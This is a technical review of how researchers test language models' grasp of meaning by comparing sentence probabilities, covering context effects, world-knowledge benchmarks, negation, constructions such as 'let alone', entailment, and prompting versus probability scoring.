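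None of these studies added this kind of context to the sentences about the cure. A researcher could put several odd but possible events before each pair, such as a plumber winning a poetry prize or a guest repairing a hotel's lift, and check whether "guest" then scores higher than "medication". If it did, the earlier low scores would partly reflect what models expect from ordinary text. If "medication" still scored higher, there would be much stronger evidence that models keep relying on word relatedness despite the context.

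## Whether an earlier sentence changes the scores as its meaning requires

A model that tracks meaning should give "The girl had a little beak" a higher probability after a sentence that mentions her canary costume than after one that doesn't explain the beak. Whether models pass depends a good deal on which words the researcher scores.

### A girl with a beak

In their 2024 study, Kauf and colleagues ran this test on the same base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT that they used for the swapped roles. Each of the 100 items has two target sentences:

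- B: "The bird had a little beak and a bright yellow tail."
- G: "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail."

The second can appear alone, after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween" (the costume context), or after "Anna was definitely a very cute child" (the child context). The study sets three criteria:

- General plausibility: P(B) > P(G)
- Context-dependent plausibility: P(G | costume) > P(G)
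- Context sensitivity: P(G | costume) > P(G | child)

Kauf and colleagues checked each inequality twice, once with the probability of the whole target sentence and once with the probability of the critical word, "beak", given everything before it. The table gives the range across the six models.

| Criterion | Critical word | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| General plausibility | 90–98% | 90–94% |
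| Context-dependent plausibility | 93–95% | 92–100% |
| Context sensitivity | 90–99% | 76–84% |

Context-dependent plausibility is the easiest of the three to pass. A sentence that opens a text is one of many possible openings, so almost any related sentence before it will make it more probable. Four of the six models passed on every item when scored on whole sentences, but failed context sensitivity on 16% to 24% of items. In those failures, the child context must have raised the sentence's probability even more than the costume context did.

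Context sensitivity is the most important criterion here because it requires the right context to help more than the wrong one. It is also the criterion on which the two ways of scoring disagree. The base version of MPT passed on 99% of items when scored on the critical word and 76% when scored on the whole sentence. The instruction-tuned Mistral had the smallest gap, passing on 90% and 84%.

Kauf and colleagues attribute the gap to the words that follow the odd one. The models do give "beak" a low probability after a sentence about a cute child. But they quickly adjust after that, and "and a bright yellow tail" becomes easy to predict. In some cases these later words were even more probable than after the sentence about the costume.

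That last detail is essential to the explanation. If the later words were equally probable in both contexts, they would add the same amount to both scores and the order would stay the same. To reverse the order, the rest of the sentence has to favour the wrong context, as in this invented example:

| Part of the sentence | After the costume | After the cute child |
|---|---|---|
| The girl had a little | −14 | −11 |
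| beak | **−5** | −9 |
| and a bright yellow tail. | −16 | −14 |
| **Whole sentence** | −35 | **−34** |

"Beak" is about 55 times as probable after the costume, but the sentence as a whole is more probable after the cute child.

In the top row, the two contexts differ, so "The girl had a little" can also be more probable after one than after the other. Kauf and colleagues don't mention this possible cause of the gap. They say that the probabilities are identical until the odd word appears, which is true when two sentences have the same opening and the same context. Using the same target twice doesn't cancel each context's effect on words unrelated to the beak. Separate totals for the three parts of the sentence would show how much of the gap comes from the opening and how much from the ending.

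The scores on the critical word also followed human judgments. In the reading experiment that the items come from, people said whether the sentence made sense to them, or whether it would make sense to somebody who hadn't seen the context. The models' scores resembled the human answers more closely when both were based on the same information (similarity of 0.40 to 0.51 on the study's measure) than when they weren't (0.30 to 0.40). Kauf and colleagues call the match remarkable, which seems too strong for a difference of about 0.1, though it was statistically reliable in every model.

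Many studies score whole sentences by default, and these results give little reason to change that for isolated pairs, since whole-sentence and critical-word scoring nearly agree on general plausibility. When the context changes, whole-sentence figures may understate what the models understood, so a low score is weak evidence that a model missed the point of the context. It's better to report the critical word's score as well, but not alone, because some sentences have no single word that makes them odd. Critical-word figures may also overstate what the models understood, since "canary" may make "beak" more likely by association alone.

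### World knowledge in two contexts

Each item in EWoK, the world-knowledge test by Ivanova and colleagues, pairs two contexts with two targets, and each target is worth half a point. The two contexts usually differ by only a word or two, which leaves less room for association. The score covers the whole target, but the targets are short, so few irrelevant words can affect it.

The items cover 11 domains, which Ivanova and colleagues chose because people seem to have dedicated mental or neural mechanisms for them. Many are present in infants before they can talk. The table shows a typical item from each domain, with the alternatives separated by a slash. "Best model" is the highest score in that domain, so the model varies by domain.

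| Domain | Context | Target | Average of 20 models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | A is polite / rude towards B | A is respecting / insulting B | 86% | 95% | 100% |
| Social properties | A can / cannot be depended upon | A is trustworthy / untrustworthy | 84% | 91% | 100% |
| Material dynamics | A's item is fabric / liquid | A can fold / pour it | 82% | 89% | 91% |
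| Social relations | A pays B / B pays A a salary | A is B's boss / B is A's boss | 76% | 86% | 99% |
| Quantitative properties | A needs / does not need more | A has not enough / enough | 73% | 82% | 99% |
| Physical dynamics | A speck on the ball is / is not rotating | The ball is rolling / sliding | 71% | 92% | 83% |
| Agent properties | A likes X less than Y / Y less than X | A prefers Y to X / X to Y | 68% | 78% | 98% |
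| Physical interactions | A dropped / lifted X | X is moving toward / away from the ground | 67% | 76% | 91% |
| Material properties | A can / cannot see through X | X is transparent / opaque | 67% | 76% | 92% |
| Physical relations | X takes up more space than Y / Y than X | X is bigger than Y / Y than X | 63% | 72% | 89% |
| Spatial relations | X is to the left / right of Y | Y is to the right / left of X | 62% | 75% | 96% |

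Overall, people scored 95%. The best model, the instruction-tuned 40-billion-parameter Falcon, scored 80%, and GPT-2 XL scored 66%. Size helped only modestly, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 both scored 77.5%. These were openly available models from 2024 or earlier, so the table can't show whether the strongest current models still score below people, or by how much.

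A model earns half a point when it gets only one of an item's two targets right, so a score of 80% could mean that it got both right on 60% of items and one right on the rest.

A single model beat people in one domain, physical dynamics. Phi-1.5, a small model trained largely on text written by other models, scored 92%, while people scored 83%. But that domain has only 15 templates, and people's low score may mean that some of its items are unclear.

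The order of the domains could reflect what the models have learned, or just how much the wording helps. "Polite" goes with "respecting" and "rude" with "insulting", so word association favors the correct answer. In the spatial item it favors the wrong one, since a model that tends to repeat recent words will assign "right" a higher probability after a context containing "right". Ivanova and colleagues tested a simple baseline that compares the words in each context and target without regard to their order. It averaged only 39%, so word association alone can't solve the set. Still, the language models, unlike people, did better where the baseline did better.

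In a regression on the models' answers, the domain still mattered after adjusting for word frequency, length and type of item. The regression did not include the baseline's score, so it can't rule out association as a reason for the differences between domains. But contexts that merely swap two names were no harder than others, other things being equal. Both contexts in those items contain the same words, so those items should have been harder if the models relied only on association.

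Models also did better when the context stated the concept directly than when they had to infer it. For example, "A likes X less than Y" directly states which one A prefers, whereas paying somebody a salary only implies being that person's boss.

### Models trained on as much text as a child hears

BabyLM is an annual competition to train language models on no more text than a person might meet while learning a language. Entrants may use up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The 2025 tests included EWoK, and *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on it only a few points above 50%. Some of the same models scored about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, the grammar benchmark. So 100 million words seems to be enough to learn a lot of grammar, but not enough for these models to learn what follows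 from, for example, one person being on another's left.

Children learn such things from a similar amount of language, but they can also look at what is on their left. So the comparison doesn't show that people learn them more efficiently from words than language models do.

EWoK is also a poor way to rank small models, because their scores are so close to chance. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) found near-chance scores both for its own models, which were trained further with several kinds of feedback, and for the competition's baseline. If models tend to succeed or fail on whole templates, a gap of two points between entries could easily be luck. However, one 2025 entry reported a gain of about 20% on EWoK from a tokeniser that splits words into meaningful parts, such as stems and endings. If that is a relative gain, it would lift a model from 50% to 60%, more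 than most entries achieved by any method, so the experiment would be worth repeating.

The method remains in use. The call for the 2026 competition, *BabyLM Turns 4* by Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), says that much of the evaluation will again compare the probabilities of two texts. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists EWoK among that year's official tests. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports EWoK scores only as supplementary results, partly because they appear noisier than scores on other tests.

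The same study treats entity tracking, another BabyLM test, in the same way. A text describes which objects are in several numbered boxes and then how somebody moves them. The model has to give the correct contents of a box a higher probability than four wrong answers, such as what the box held earlier or what is in the box next to it, so guessing would score 20%. Since 2025 the competition has scored this test by probability instead of having the model write the answer.

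In *Dialogue Is Not Enough*, the baseline scored 28% on a test of following objects between boxes, and the best of the new models scored 36%. The new models were much worse than the baseline at grammar, with none above 57% on BLiMP. Something in the wording of the wrong answers probably makes them easier to reject, since a model that can barely tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones is unlikely to be able to follow objects between boxes.

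### A cake that nobody baked

A sentence can introduce something that later sentences can refer to, which linguists call a discourse entity. A speaker can say "It was the best thing at the picnic" about the cake after "Michael baked a cake", but not after "Michael didn't bake a cake", because the second sentence doesn't introduce a cake.

To test whether models respect this difference, Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, compared how probable the remark about the picnic was after each sentence. They worried that a direct comparison could mislead. If one context had a single very likely continuation, every other continuation would lose probability, including the one under test. They therefore added a control, "and it's not a big deal", in which "it" doesn't refer to a cake. With R for the remark about the picnic, N for the control and C for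 the context, the score is:

P(R | C) / (P(R | C) + P(N | C))

The score should be higher after "baked" than after "didn't bake". GPT-2 and GPT-3 passed almost every item of this kind. They did equally well on the contrast between managing and failing to bake a cake, and between baking one and wanting to. But they were at chance on "I know that Michael baked a cake" against "I doubt that Michael baked a cake". People weren't consistent on that contrast either. When told that somebody doubts Carla got a pet rat, many accepted "It is very noisy at night", apparently as a reason for the doubt.

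The control creates a new problem, because a model can pass when only the control's score changes. The comparison depends only on the gap between log P(R | C) and log P(N | C). Suppose the remark about the picnic scores −20 after both sentences, while "it's not a big deal" scores −18 after "baked" and −15 after "didn't bake". The gap widens from 2 to 5 and the model passes, although the negation hasn't changed the score of the remark that refers to the cake. Schuster and Linzen recognised this risk, since negated clauses may simply tend to come before remarks like "it's not a big deal".

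Schuster and Linzen's second experiment avoids the problem by mentioning two things in the same context: "Mary found a shirt at the store but she didn't find a hat." The model should assign a higher probability to "The shirt is blue" than to "The hat is blue". No control is necessary because both continuations follow the same text. They also swapped the nouns and the order of the clauses, which gives four versions of each item. A model that always assigns the shirt sentence a higher probability will get two of the four right.

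Most of the models did better than chance on single versions, but few were consistent. GPT-3 got all four versions right on only slightly more than half of the negation items. The smallest GPT-2 chose the same noun in all four versions for 52% of items, and GPT-3 did so for 7%. On those items, the model's choice did not depend on which thing Mary had found. People chose the expected continuation almost every time.

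The models also made these mistakes when generating text. Schuster and Linzen had GPT-2 XL and GPT-3 continue the same contexts with a sentence starting with "The". More than 20% of the continuations referred to something that the context had not introduced. Given a context in which Chris managed to knit a hat but failed to knit a bag, GPT-3 continued, "The bag is not stuffed." Low scores on this test therefore don't arise only because it compares two sentences that the model would never generate.

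Schuster and Linzen thought that more training data alone was unlikely to fix this. In *LIEDER*, Zhu and Frank (2024) tested newer models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3 with up to 70 billion parameters. Their test sentences used the same noun twice, as in "John owns a dog but Mark doesn't own a dog", followed by "The dog is very cute". All seven models almost always gave this continuation a higher probability when one of the men owned a dog than when neither did. This is clear progress, but the test is easier than choosing between a shirt and a hat, because the model only has to detect whether there is a dog.

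Zhu and Frank also found a likely reason for the earlier inconsistency. Models tended to refer to whatever the text had mentioned more recently, and when Zhu and Frank reanalysed the 2022 results, they found that clause order had affected accuracy there too. People showed the same tendency, so it isn't necessarily a fault.

The newer models had more trouble when both men owned a dog. "The dog is very cute" is then odd, because it's unclear which dog the speaker means, so it should score lower than when only John, who is mentioned first, owns a dog. Only Llama 3 70B did better than chance on this comparison, while people were right 75% of the time. Changing the text to "Mark owns a different dog" improved the models' accuracy, and Zhu and Frank conclude that models don't reliably treat a second "a dog" as a new dog.

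Another of their results is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The models nearly always gave "The dogs are very cute" a higher probability when two men each had a dog than when only one did, which would be unlikely if they treated both mentions as the same dog. The models may instead represent both dogs but still allow "the dog" to refer to the one mentioned last. With only 16 items per comparison, 75% is just 12 correct answers, so it's also uncertain how strongly people object to the singular.

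## Whether scores track negation, inference and the meaning of constructions

Knowing which words usually occur together helps a model recognise plausible events, but it helps much less with "not" or "let alone", which can appear in a sentence about almost anything. To predict what follows such a sentence, a model has to work out how these words change the sentence's meaning.

### Negation

In *What BERT is not* (2019), Allyson Ettinger compared the probabilities that BERT gives to "bird" and "tree" after "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". She tested two sizes of BERT on sentences like these for 18 nouns. Both gave the true ending the higher probability for every noun when the sentence lacked "not", but for none when it included "not".

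Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added "not" to tens of thousands of factual statements with a missing word. The larger BERT model gave "fly" a log probability of −0.5 after "Birds can" and −0.3 after "Birds cannot". They concluded that models mostly ignore negation, but their results are more mixed. The ranking of possible answers usually changed little, with correlations above 0.84 for six of the eight groups of facts. However, the top answer stayed the same in at most 54% of cases in any group. For example, it changed from "Toyota" after "Lexus is owned by" to "Ferrari" after "Lexus is not owned by".

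Two rankings can also be similar because both sentences need a company name to complete them. Kassner and Schütze checked this by comparing questions with different subjects, such as where Einstein and Newton were born. In most groups, changing the subject altered the ranking more than adding "not" did, so negation affected BERT's rankings only weakly.

An objection to both studies is that people seldom say "A robin is not a tree", because nobody would think it was one. Speakers usually negate something that a listener might otherwise believe. Without a context that suggests such a belief, a negated sentence does little to make any particular ending more probable, and "bird" is at least related to robins.

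Ettinger tested this with sentences from an experiment on human readers. Some are natural things to say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", and others are less natural, such as "Vitamins and proteins aren't very bad". The table shows how often the larger BERT gave the true ending the higher probability.

| | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sentences | 75% | 100% |
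| Less natural sentences | 75% | 0% |

The percentages appear to come from only eight sentences each, but a difference of eight to none is unlikely to be due to chance. Ettinger suspects that the natural statements are more common in the training text. If so, BERT may have learned what people say about quitting smoking without learning what "not" does in general. Human readers aren't a perfect standard either, since in the experiment that supplied the robin sentences, their N400 responses showed that they also found "bird" easier to process than "tree" after "A robin is not a".

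*Language models are not naysayers* (2023) cites a 2022 study by Gubelmann and Handschuh that found earlier tests had underestimated how well models handle negation. The low scores on the robin sentences are therefore poor evidence that models can't handle "not" where people would normally use it.

Kassner and Schütze suggested that negated sentences might be too rare in training text for models to learn negation. They trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial set of sentences such as "x is good" and "x is not bad", half of them negated. It correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but only about 20% of new ones that followed from the same pattern. When they trained it further to label sentences as true or false, it got all the new ones right. So rarity can't be the only difficulty, at least for a small model whose training text contains only these statements.

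*Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) tests newer models by scoring the same continuation after several contexts, much as Schuster and Linzen did with the cake. The study adds double negation, as in "It's not true that Michael didn't bake a cake". A later remark about the cake makes sense after this sentence because the two negations cancel out.

On contrasts of this kind, every model gave the continuation a higher probability after the plain statement than after the single negation. Three of them had trouble with double negation, and two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models gave the continuation a higher probability after the single negation than after the double. Adding "in fact" made the continuation more probable after double negation than after single negation, as it should be, but it also made every model give it a higher probability after the single negation than after the plain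 statement. "In fact" often introduces a correction, so it may fit better after a denial whatever the continuation refers to. If so, these scores reflect both how coherent the texts are and how the models handle negation.

### Nine constructions

Constructions allow a similar test without an unnatural "not". In CxMP, Oba and Sugawara present a sentence that contains a construction, then two possible statements about what it means. The table shows five of their nine constructions, with names filled in and the correct choice in bold.

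| Sentence | Follow-up |
|---|---|
| Gianna covered Nancy with a coat. | The one who provided the coat is **Gianna** / Nancy. |
| Gianna bought Nancy a gift. | The one who received the gift is **Nancy** / Gianna. |
| The harder you work, the stronger you become. Gianna works harder than Nancy. | The one who becomes stronger is **Gianna** / Nancy. |
| Gianna pushed her way into the room. | She did so **with** / without effort. |
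| Gianna kicked at the ball. | Whether the ball was affected is **unclear** / clear. |

The score is the mean log probability per token of the whole text. Models trained on about as much text as a child hears performed near chance. Among the ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, performance on most constructions began to improve at around 1.4 billion. Performance on "let alone" and "the harder, the stronger" improved substantially only in larger models. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 failed on some constructions, while GPT-5, which the researchers had to test with prompts, interpreted most of them correctly.

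Instruction tuning raised Llama's scores on patterns that show who did what to whom, such as "bought Nancy a gift", but lowered them on "let alone" and "the harder, the stronger". Further training therefore doesn't improve the interpretation of constructions as one general skill.

An average accuracy near 50% can hide a consistent strategy. A model that always prefers "Gianna" after the sentence about the coat answers correctly when asked who provided the coat, but incorrectly when asked who received it. Oba and Sugawara measured such biases in OLMo 2 during training by comparing the two kinds of question and by swapping the names. The biases started small, grew, and then shrank as accuracy improved. The model seems to have guessed at first, then used shortcuts such as choosing the nearest name, and later relied on them less.

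OLMo 2 learned grammar much earlier than the meaning of constructions. It reached about 80% on BLiMP after roughly 50 billion tokens and then gained only a point or two, whereas its CxMP scores kept rising until the end of training. The two tests also differ in difficulty and format, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much later meaning comes. The results do show that a model that scores well on grammar may still have much to learn about what grammatical patterns mean.

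Oba and Sugawara replaced the content words in four constructions with invented ones to see how much the models depended on familiar words. Llama 3.1 70B's scores fell sharply but stayed slightly above chance. The fall was smaller for patterns that contain a preposition such as "into" or "out of", which suggests movement even when the verb is meaningless.

Oba and Sugawara contrast this drop with people's ability to infer something about an event from a sentence like "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax". But their human evidence comes from a 2006 experiment with different materials, and they didn't test people on the invented-word version of CxMP. People might find some of those items hard too. The result shows that this model needed familiar verbs and nouns to do well, but not how far it fell short of people.

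### Subtracting the preference after "or"

*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* tests "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". Each of them compares two things on a scale, such as a tiny rock and a huge one. To separate the construction's effect from world knowledge, the study scores each pair of follow-ups twice, once after the construction and once after a plain "or", which implies no such comparison. These log probabilities are invented:

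| First sentence | "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one." | "Lifting a tiny rock is harder than lifting a huge one." | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one. | −14.0 | −17.5 | 3.5 |
| I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one. | −15.0 | −17.0 | 2.0 |

The model prefers "easier" after both sentences. Suppose that knowledge about rocks contributes 1.6 to the preference, and that "easier" being a more common word than "harder" contributes another 0.4. Both influences are present after "or", where they account for the whole difference of 2.0. They are also present after "let alone", so subtracting removes them:

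(1.6 + 0.4 + effect of "let alone") − (1.6 + 0.4) = 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5

The item counts as correct because the result is above zero. A model that processed "let alone" exactly like "or" would get a result of zero, whatever it had learned about rocks. Anything that makes both follow-ups more probable after "let alone", such as a general expectation of sentences about difficulty, also cancels out.

The subtraction works only if world knowledge has the same effect after both sentences. But "let alone" might cue the topic of difficulty and so strengthen the effect of world knowledge about rocks. If that effect rose from 1.6 to 2.5, the model would pass without tracking which of the two things "let alone" marks as harder.

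The study's second set of items can detect this. "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" implies, absurdly, that the tiny rock is harder to lift. A model that understands the construction should shift probability towards that conclusion, even if it still assigns the sensible follow-up a higher probability overall, while a model that only relies more on world knowledge should shift probability away from it. Pythia 12B learned to handle these items at about the same stage of training as the sensible ones, though its final accuracy on them was somewhat lower. This is good evidence that it learned the direction of the comparison. Two smaller Ettin models depended more on whether the conclusion was sensible, especially early in training.

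The main results cover 36 models and only the sensible items, with about 3,500 sentence pairs per construction. The study also tested models on the constructions' grammar. For example, "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" is odd because "let alone" normally needs a negative, whereas "and" would be fine in its place. The table gives average accuracy across the four constructions for some of the models.

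| Model | Parameters | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 125 million | 98.4% | 50.9% |
| GPT-2 | 125 million | 99.3% | 61.7% |
| Pythia | 160 million | 98.0% | 36.2% |
| Ettin (left-to-right) | 1 billion | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| OPT | 6.7 billion | 97.0% | 63.1% |
| Olmo 3 | 7 billion | 94.6% | 80.1% |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 96.3% | 96.5% |

Most models below about 400 million parameters scored at or below chance on meaning. Above that, larger models generally did better, but a 1-billion-parameter Ettin model beat OPT 6.7B by 29 points, so size only partly explains the scores. The small Pythia scored 36.2%, which means that "let alone" usually moved its preference in the wrong direction, and the study doesn't explain why.

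*Unpacking Let Alone* found that a 125-million-parameter OPT model trained on 100 million tokens learned the form of "let alone" but not its meaning. The newer study criticizes its test items, which included "I couldn't lift the orange crate, let alone the green crate". Nothing about the colours suggests that the crates differ in weight, so a model might fail because it can't infer which scale the speaker has in mind.

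That criticism is fair, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result for small models. The OPT model in the table has the same number of parameters, was trained on about 180 billion tokens, and still scored at chance on sentences with an obvious scale, so unclear items can't explain its failure. The newer study also says that models trained on only as much text as a child encounters fail all its tests of meaning, but none of the 36 models it lists was trained on so little.

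The criticism of the crates also applies to CxMP, since many of its "let alone" items compare people known only by name. CxMP also requires the model to give the correct follow-up the higher probability, whereas the subtraction test requires only a shift in the right direction. These differences may be why "let alone" looks harder for models in CxMP. A model that passes the subtraction test but fails CxMP has learned something about the construction but can't yet apply it without help from the rest of the sentence.

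Pythia 12B's knowledge of the constructions' meaning tended to improve along with its scores on physical relations in EWoK, the world-knowledge test (a correlation of 0.48). This could mean that knowing about sizes and weights helps a model learn constructions that compare them. But the correlation comes from 19 saved copies of one model, and the researchers looked at each EWoK domain separately, so a correlation this large in one of them could easily be chance.

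### Entailment

The follow-ups about rocks test one inference at a time. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* offers a more general test, the equation described earlier for idealised speakers who avoid redundancy. The probability that such a speaker says y after x is:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(information that y adds after x − effort of saying y)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Taking logarithms of the earlier equation turns it into a score that is zero when x entails y:

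score(x, y) = [log p(x y) − log p(x, end)] − [log p(y y) − log p(y, end)]

As before, "end" means that the text stops there. With invented numbers, the scores after "I have two cats" might be:

| Next sentence | First bracket | Second bracket | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have a cat. | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| One is orange. | −4 | −9 | 5 |

Having two cats entails having a cat, so the first score is zero. The colour is new information, so the second sentence is more worth saying and gets a higher score.

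Counting sentences in real text is an impractical way to get these probabilities. Estimates accompanying the proof suggest that about 10 billion sentences would be enough for four-word sentences, but ten-word sentences would need ten million times as many. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences that nobody has written, although texts that repeat a sentence remain a problem. A later correction to the proof adds that rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other can also score zero.

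*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* tried the test on models including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters. On four broad collections of sentence pairs, the scores separated entailment from non-entailment better than chance, and did so better in models that predicted text more accurately. But entailed sentences scored higher, the opposite of what the theory predicted. The direction was also reversed for pairs that tested "all" and "some" or active and passive sentences, though it matched the theory for pairs that tested "and" and "or".

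One explanation is that people are much more redundant than the theory predicts. The researchers searched books, news, reviews and other text for sentences entailed by the five before them. These made up between 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences, depending on the source. The researchers roughly calculated that speakers who avoided redundancy would produce them less than once in 20,000 sentences, so even the lowest figure is about 50 times too high. Some of the redundant sentences repeated a point for emphasis. Others drew a conclusion, as when a restaurant reviewer criticised the oysters in detail and then called them disappointing.

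Stating the first sentence several times before scoring the second did not restore the predicted direction, and the reversed test worked even better. This counts against the idea that people repeat themselves to make sure listeners don't miss anything, because the earlier repetitions should have removed the need for more. The researchers think it more likely that people give reasons before a conclusion to make the conclusion easier to follow. Their version of this idea allows the direction to reverse but doesn't predict the exceptions for "and" and "or".

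Word overlap could also contribute, because an entailed sentence often repeats words from the one before it, and repeated words are easier to predict. Oba and Sugawara warn that overlap can reveal the answer in collections of this kind. But overlap probably isn't the whole explanation, because "All the dogs barked" and "Some of the dogs barked" share most of their words in either order, and the test was reversed for such pairs too.

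The direction of the score varies between kinds of sentence, so a researcher has to check it for each kind before using the score to tell whether one sentence entails another. The results show that entailment affects the models' predictions, but they don't support the theory's explanation of how.

### Rules that connect several predictions

A model that understands "not" should treat "A golden retriever is a dog" and "A golden retriever is not a dog" as incompatible. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, propose scoring a model's predictions for such sentences together. They treat each prediction as a true-or-false statement that a certain word is an acceptable continuation. They then write a logical rule that the statements should obey and compute the probability that the model's predictions obey it.

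A word's raw token probability isn't the probability that the word is acceptable, because hundreds of acceptable words may share the total probability. The small model SmolLM2 gives "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and 0.000033 after "A computer is an". Richardson and colleagues adjust for this by multiplying each word's odds by the effective number of plausible continuations, which they estimate from the entropy of the most probable ones. That number is about 53 after "is not an" and 61 after "is an".

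For negation, the rule is that exactly one of the two statements should be true. If a and b are their adjusted probabilities, then:

P(exactly one is true) = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

A model that put both adjusted probabilities at 0.5 would score 0.5, so an item counts as correct only if its score is above 0.5. This happens only when one adjusted probability is above 0.5 and the other is below it.

That requirement is stricter than an ordinary comparison of the two probabilities. Richardson and colleagues report adjusted probabilities of 0.58 and 0.001 for "airplane", which would pass. But applying their formula to the numbers they print gives about 0.23 and 0.002, and the rule then has a probability of only 0.23. The model would fail the item although it makes "airplane" 168 times as probable after "is not an" as after "is an", which an ordinary comparison would count as a clear success.

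They tested base models from three families on several kinds of rule, using facts from databases. The table shows how often the smallest and largest model in each family beat chance on two of these kinds of rule.

| Family | Parameters | Negation | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million / 12 billion | 18.5% / 19.2% | 79.7% / 45.2% |
| Llama 3 | 1 billion / 8 billion | 23.1% / 22.7% | 68.7% / 50.0% |
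| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion / 14 billion | 17.2% / 20.9% | 82.8% / 64.1% |

The negation scores don't show that the models ignore "not", although they resemble BERT's results on the robin sentences. A model fails if it rates a word plausible both with and without "not", but also if it rates the word unlikely in both, perhaps because people seldom write either sentence. The scores were similar when the researchers changed how many continuations they counted as plausible, but they applied the one-half requirement each time. Reporting how often the word became more probable in the correct context would separate these two kinds of failure.

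Under the implication rule, if "dog" is acceptable after "A golden retriever is a", then "mammal" should be too. Larger models broke this rule more often. In the Gemma family, the share of items in which the broader word was more probable than the specific one fell from 65% in the smallest model to 30% in the largest. Richardson and colleagues caution that this doesn't make larger models worse reasoners. People usually call a golden retriever a dog, because "mammal" is less informative. A model that has learned this habit will give "mammal" a low probability, even if it has also learned that every dog is a mammal.

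## Probabilities compared with prompted answers and internal representations

A model that gives "mammal" a low probability after "A golden retriever is a" might still answer "yes" if asked whether a golden retriever is a mammal. Its sentence probabilities may therefore not show everything it has learned. Researchers can also prompt the model with questions about the sentences, or examine the internal states it computes while processing them.

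### What a question adds to the test

Hu and Levy (2023) argue in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that a prompt tests two abilities at once. To say which of two sentences is better, a model has to distinguish between them, but it also has to interpret the question and answer in the required form. If the answer is wrong, the researcher can't tell which ability was missing.

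They compared the two methods on three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. There were four tasks:

| Task | Probability method | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a word | Probability of "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" | Which word comes next? |
| Choose a word | "The archer released the arrow" against "the interview" | Which of these two words is more likely to come next? |
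| Judge a sentence | "Every child has studied" against "Every child have studied" | Is this a good sentence of English? |
| Compare sentences | The same | Which of these two sentences is better? |

Hu and Levy read the prompted answers from token probabilities too, for example by comparing the probabilities of "1" and "2" after a question about two numbered sentences. The methods differ in whether the model assigns a probability to the sentence itself or to an answer about it.

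Sentence and word probabilities gave the best results in almost every comparison. An exception relevant to tests of meaning came from the archer pairs, the study's only test of plausibility, where the two GPT-3.5 models did relatively well with one of the three prompt wordings. So even in 2023, the evidence against prompting was weaker for plausibility than for grammar. The methods also agreed less when the question was less like predicting the next word.

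The comparison was uneven in the task of judging single sentences. The probability method compared the two sentences with each other, but the prompted model had to answer "Yes" to one and "No" to the other without seeing them together. A model that tended to answer "Yes" would do badly even if it was much surer about the grammatical sentence. Showing both sentences in one question raised the accuracy of every model that had scored above chance.

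Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. They suggest treating the model's probabilities as its competence, the linguists' term for what a speaker knows, and its prompted answers as its performance, which also depends on the task. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction for language models. He argues that people can correct a slip if they have more time, but that extra time doesn't help a language model, so its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy point out that a model may correct its errors when the prompt includes examples or lets it write out its reasoning first. In that case, the earlier failure didn't reflect everything the model could do with what it had learned.

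Measuring only probabilities can also underestimate a model's ability. In a small follow-up in Mandarin, one GPT-3.5 model ranked about 60% of the pairs correctly by probability and about 80% when prompted to compare the sentences.

### Four prompts for plausibility

Hu and Levy had asked models which word was likely to come next. In the first experiment of their 2024 study, Kauf and colleagues instead asked directly about the plausibility of events, using the swapped-role sentences and the award-and-battle pairs. The models were again the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT.

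Sentence probabilities gave similar results across the three families, but prompts did not. Falcon and MPT scored at chance with every prompt, while Mistral's accuracy depended on the wording. These are its results on the unlikely swaps, such as the boy tutoring the nanny:

| Method | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 82% | 73% |
| Choose the more plausible of two sentences | 63% | 84% |
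| Rate each sentence from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% |
| Say whether each sentence is plausible | 14% | 46% |

A fourth prompt, which began by defining plausibility, scored 50% with both versions.

The rows have different chance levels. In the last row, the model has to answer correctly about both sentences, so guessing would score 25%. The base model's 14% suggests that it tended to give the same answer whatever the sentence, since a model that always answers "Yes" gets no pairs right. For the ratings, a model that chose at random would score 43%, not the 50% that Kauf and colleagues give as chance, because their definition requires the plausible sentence to get the higher rating, so a tie counts as a failure.

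The tuned model's 84% is the study's clearest case of a prompt outperforming probability, and it is close to the 82% that the base model scored by probability. Instruction tuning apparently made what Mistral had learned about these events easier to elicit with prompts and harder to detect from sentence probabilities, rather than erasing it.

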